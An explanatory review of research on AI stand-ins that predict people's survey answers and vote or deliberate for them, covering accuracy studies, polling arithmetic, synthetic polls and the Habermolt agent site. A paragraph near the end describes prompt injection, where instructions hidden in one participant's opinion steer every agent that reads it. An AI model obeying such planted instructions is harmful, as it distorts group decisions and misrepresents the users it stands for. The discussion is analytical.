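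The large gain is less surprising given how little data 13 people provide. Each proposal appears in only about 13 of their comparisons, so chance can easily shift its win rate by 14 points, and even a rough idea of which proposals are popular would help. The participants were also volunteers, so the results are weak evidence about Brazilians in general. The researchers concluded that language models were not ready for use in a full system of this kind.

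### How closely stand-ins match real people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI stand-ins for Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and asked the stand-ins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people.

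To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between a person's answer and the stand-in's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the stand-in answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had stand-ins that did so too.

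| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers hardly improved accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but 0.20 is still weak. The study also identifies five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** Stand-ins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model without personal information than to those of the real person.
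- **Stereotyping.** The answers were closer still to those of a stand-in that had only demographic facts.
- **Unequal representation.** Stand-ins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** They trusted people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology, including hiring algorithms.
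- **Excessive rationality.** They knew facts that the people didn't know and avoided some common errors of judgement.

The team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation in any version was 0.23. Part of the difficulty is the task itself. A conventional statistical model that learned from 650 other people's answers to the same question still stayed below 0.29, so even 500 of a person's answers may be little help in predicting how they will respond to something new.

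Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to the long-running US General Social Survey from these interviews.

| Method of prediction | Matched the person's answer |
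|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a stand-in's accuracy by how consistently the person repeats their own answers. By that measure the best stand-ins here score 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. The stand-ins close two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

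The two studies' results also seem more different than they are because the studies report different correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, while theirs correlated answers across people for each question. Suppose Carla rates free school meals, longer library hours and higher parking fees at 7, 4 and 2, and David rates them at 5, 4 and 1. If both stand-ins answer 6, 4 and 2, the correlation across questions is above 0.95 for each person, because Carla and David both like school meals best and parking fees least. But the stand-ins' identical answers don't show that Carla is keener than David on school meals.

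The personality results in Park and colleagues' study show the same problem. Stand-ins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was as large as if they had predicted the average score for everyone.

However, some of the improvement is real. When Claude had only demographic facts, its answers matched a generic stand-in's more often than the actual person's. When it also had the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic stand-in 64%. The added information also roughly halved seven of the eight distortions measured, but it did not reduce excessive rationality. In economic games played for real money, no stand-in predicted choices better than the group average did.

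The task in the interview study was also easier. Its questions covered familiar subjects such as religion and family, and the interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten of them. Peng and colleagues tested people in new studies, which is closer to what a stand-in would face when voting on a new proposal. Three of the interview study's authors later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but they had designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

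### Why more stand-ins don't correct a biased result

Stand-ins that are usually right can still get the result of a vote wrong. Suppose 52% of a population supports a proposal, and each person has a stand-in. The share of stand-ins that say yes is

(supporters × share identified correctly) + (opponents × share identified wrongly).

If 52% of citizens support a proposal and the stand-ins are right 75% of the time on both sides, the proposal gets 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 51% of the vote. The errors halve its lead over 50%, but it still passes. If the stand-ins are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, it gets 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 46% and fails. Overall accuracy is almost the same, 75% and 74.8%, so overall accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

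Polling more stand-ins reduces only random error, so in the second case a larger poll is more likely to give the wrong result. A random 100 stand-ins would, by luck, correctly show majority support about one time in five. With 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 200, and with a million it is practically zero.

A random sample of real people can correct the bias. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people and compares their answers with those of their stand-ins. On average, the stand-ins will wrongly count 15.6% of the sample as opponents (30% of 52%) and 9.6% as supporters (20% of 48%). Adding the 6-point difference to the stand-ins' 46% gives the correct 52%.

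But in this example the pollster gains almost nothing by using the stand-ins. The corrected estimate has a typical random error of 1.6 points, the same as if the pollster had simply reported the 1,000 human answers. A refined method, a form of prediction-powered inference, gives the predictions only as much weight as they deserve:

estimate = H + λ × (S_all − S_sample).

Suppose support is 53% among the people in the sample (H), 48% among their stand-ins (S_sample) and 46% among everybody's stand-ins (S_all). Support is higher among the sample's stand-ins than among everybody's, so the sample probably contains slightly too many supporters by chance. With the weight λ at 0.5, which is about the best value here, the estimate is 53 − 0.5 × (48 − 46) = 52%.

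The benefit of adding stand-ins depends on r, the correlation across people between real and predicted answers. With the best weight and a very large number of stand-ins, n human answers give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) human answers would alone. In the example, r is about 0.5, so adding stand-ins to 1,000 interviews gives the precision of about 1,330 interviews. At the average r of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, it gives the precision of about 1,040.

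Using data from 12 behavioural studies and a study of political attitudes, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that stand-ins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal information did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. Small human samples often failed to bring stable gains in precision.

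The correction works only if the sample represents the people whose answers are missing, which is a serious problem when stand-ins fill in for people who don't respond. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) tested stand-ins for chief financial officers who take part in a regular survey. The stand-ins predicted individual officers' answers, but only weakly for officers answering for the first time. Stand-ins are therefore most useful for someone who usually responds but has missed one survey. Researchers can't check them at all for people who never respond, and those people may also differ most from the rest.

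### Synthetic voters in the 2026 campaigns

Pollsters have a strong reason to try stand-ins, because only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond to their calls and texts. Several companies now sell synthetic respondents as a substitute for some kinds of human research, and in 2026 Gallup said it was studying the technology. Investors expect demand. They have put $100 million into Simile, and a competitor, Aaru, has raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though this funding is not evidence that synthetic respondents are accurate.

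Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe four tests by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the answer. In the most ambitious test, they took 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions.

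The average error was 6.6 percentage points. The system came about as close as another real poll might on President Trump's approval rating (off by 2.1 points) and on which party people would vote for in Congress (1.8). It was off by 11.0 points on the federal budget and by 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of stand-ins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected from the 52% example.

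Results were worse for parts of the population. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the system pulled each party's answers towards an even split. These errors ran in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled in the national total. More than half of the overall error may have come from estimating people's politics from census data, before the language model answered anything. Stand-ins built from interviews with real individuals would not need that estimate.

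After the November midterms, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races. In predicting the margin between the two parties, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Fourteen races is a small sample, and an average of several polls is a demanding standard, but the result gives campaigns no reason to replace polls with synthetic data.

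Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate disagreement. They can also misrepresent how opinions relate to one another. Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) cites a comparison with a major American election survey in which 48% of the relationships estimated from AI answers differed significantly from those estimated from human answers. Nearly a third of the relationships that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign that relied on the AI answers might send its message to the wrong voters.

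Campaigns also use stand-ins in simulated focus groups. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), thinks parties can use these groups to brainstorm, or to test a message when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. He advises against using them to learn how voters make sense of politics, or to make decisions as consequential as whether to join an alliance.

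In the same programme, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University worries that simulations could change public opinion itself. Politicians help determine what the public thinks about, so if they learn what voters want from simulations and repeat it in speeches, voters could come to hold opinions that were at first only simulated. Later surveys might then seem to confirm that the simulation had been right.

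### Habermolt: agents that deliberate for their users

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for absent users. The process has five steps:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views, known as its memory.
2. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through open discussions. It joins those for which the memory seems sufficient and writes an opinion for the user.
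3. Agents can read all the opinions and propose statements for the group to adopt.
4. Each agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When a new statement arrives, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update theirs.
5. Users can edit anything their agent has written. A weekly email shows them one recent action that may have misrepresented them.

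By the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 discussions. The agents often sounded alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive.

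Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users of such a site may really hold similar opinions. But the pattern resembles the lack of individuality that Peng and colleagues found, and it would make a group look more united than it is.

The team also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method was rated the most representative, while asking a single model for a specific statement produced the most concrete proposals. However, AI judges rather than users rated representativeness, and they disagreed widely. One judge found the specific statement closer to the agents' views than a standard summary 26% of the time, while the other did so 87% of the time.

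Users could have settled such questions by correcting their agents, but few did. Of the 91 people who had an agent hosted on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and colleagues also point out that a correction changes only an agent's future contributions. Users have to find and fix earlier mistakes one by one, which takes more work the more an agent has done.

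### Whether stand-ins should vote

Citizens don't have time to study every planning application or budget item, so most small decisions fall to officials and the few people who attend meetings. Stand-ins could give everyone else some influence, and even inaccurate ones might improve on a low turnout. Suppose 30% of citizens vote and 45% of them support a proposal, while 55% of the non-voters do, so true support is again 52%. Adding stand-ins for the non-voters that are right 75% of the time, for supporters and opponents alike, brings measured support to 50.3%, enough to pass. With the biased stand-ins from the earlier example, it is 46.8%, so the proposal wrongly fails, but the total is still closer to true support than the 45% from ballots alone.

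This argument assumes that the stand-ins are about as accurate for non-voters as for anyone else. The studies from Brazil and by Peng and colleagues found lower accuracy for people with less education, who in many countries also vote less. Rich data may help. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers narrowed the accuracy gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. But people who are unwilling to take the time to vote may also be unwilling to give a two-hour interview.

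Consent is a separate problem. Some people abstain on purpose, and a stand-in would turn their abstention into a vote. A company can also build a stand-in from someone's data without asking, and that person may never find out what it said. The food charity's project handled consent better, because participants helped build their models and could inspect them. Habermolt's users also agree to have an agent, but that single agreement covers every discussion the agent joins, and they may not know about most of them.

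People also change their minds, as some did in the repeated surveys about kidney patients, and one purpose of deliberation is to let them hear arguments that might persuade them. If the arguments go only to the agents, the users have no chance to be persuaded. When a Habermolt user edits an opinion, the software can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind.

Elected representatives answer to voters, but if an AI stand-in votes wrongly, it is less clear whether the user who didn't check it, the site that ran it or the company that trained the model should be held responsible. Low and colleagues warn that the people affected may never notice the damage.

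Whoever controls the model could also influence thousands of votes at once. In the 52% example, an update that made stand-ins slightly worse at recognising supporters and slightly better at recognising opponents would reverse the result while overall accuracy stayed at about 75%. Gudiño and colleagues hope that competition between suppliers will limit this danger, since citizens could switch, but switching would help less if the models shared the same tendencies. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those written by the site's own agents.

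Other participants can also interfere through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in an ordinary contribution. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this attack, which can amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the group's statement. Habermolt's agents read everyone's opinions before they propose statements, so hidden instructions in one opinion could reach all of them.

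Revel and Pénigaud recall *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. Stand-ins are less extreme because each citizen has one, but they also replace the citizen's choice with a prediction of it.

Requiring people to confirm each vote would solve much of the consent problem, but would bring back the work that stand-ins are supposed to save. A lighter safeguard would be to ask a random sample of citizens to vote for themselves on each question, and use their answers to correct the total. But the sample would then provide most of the information, as in the 52% example.
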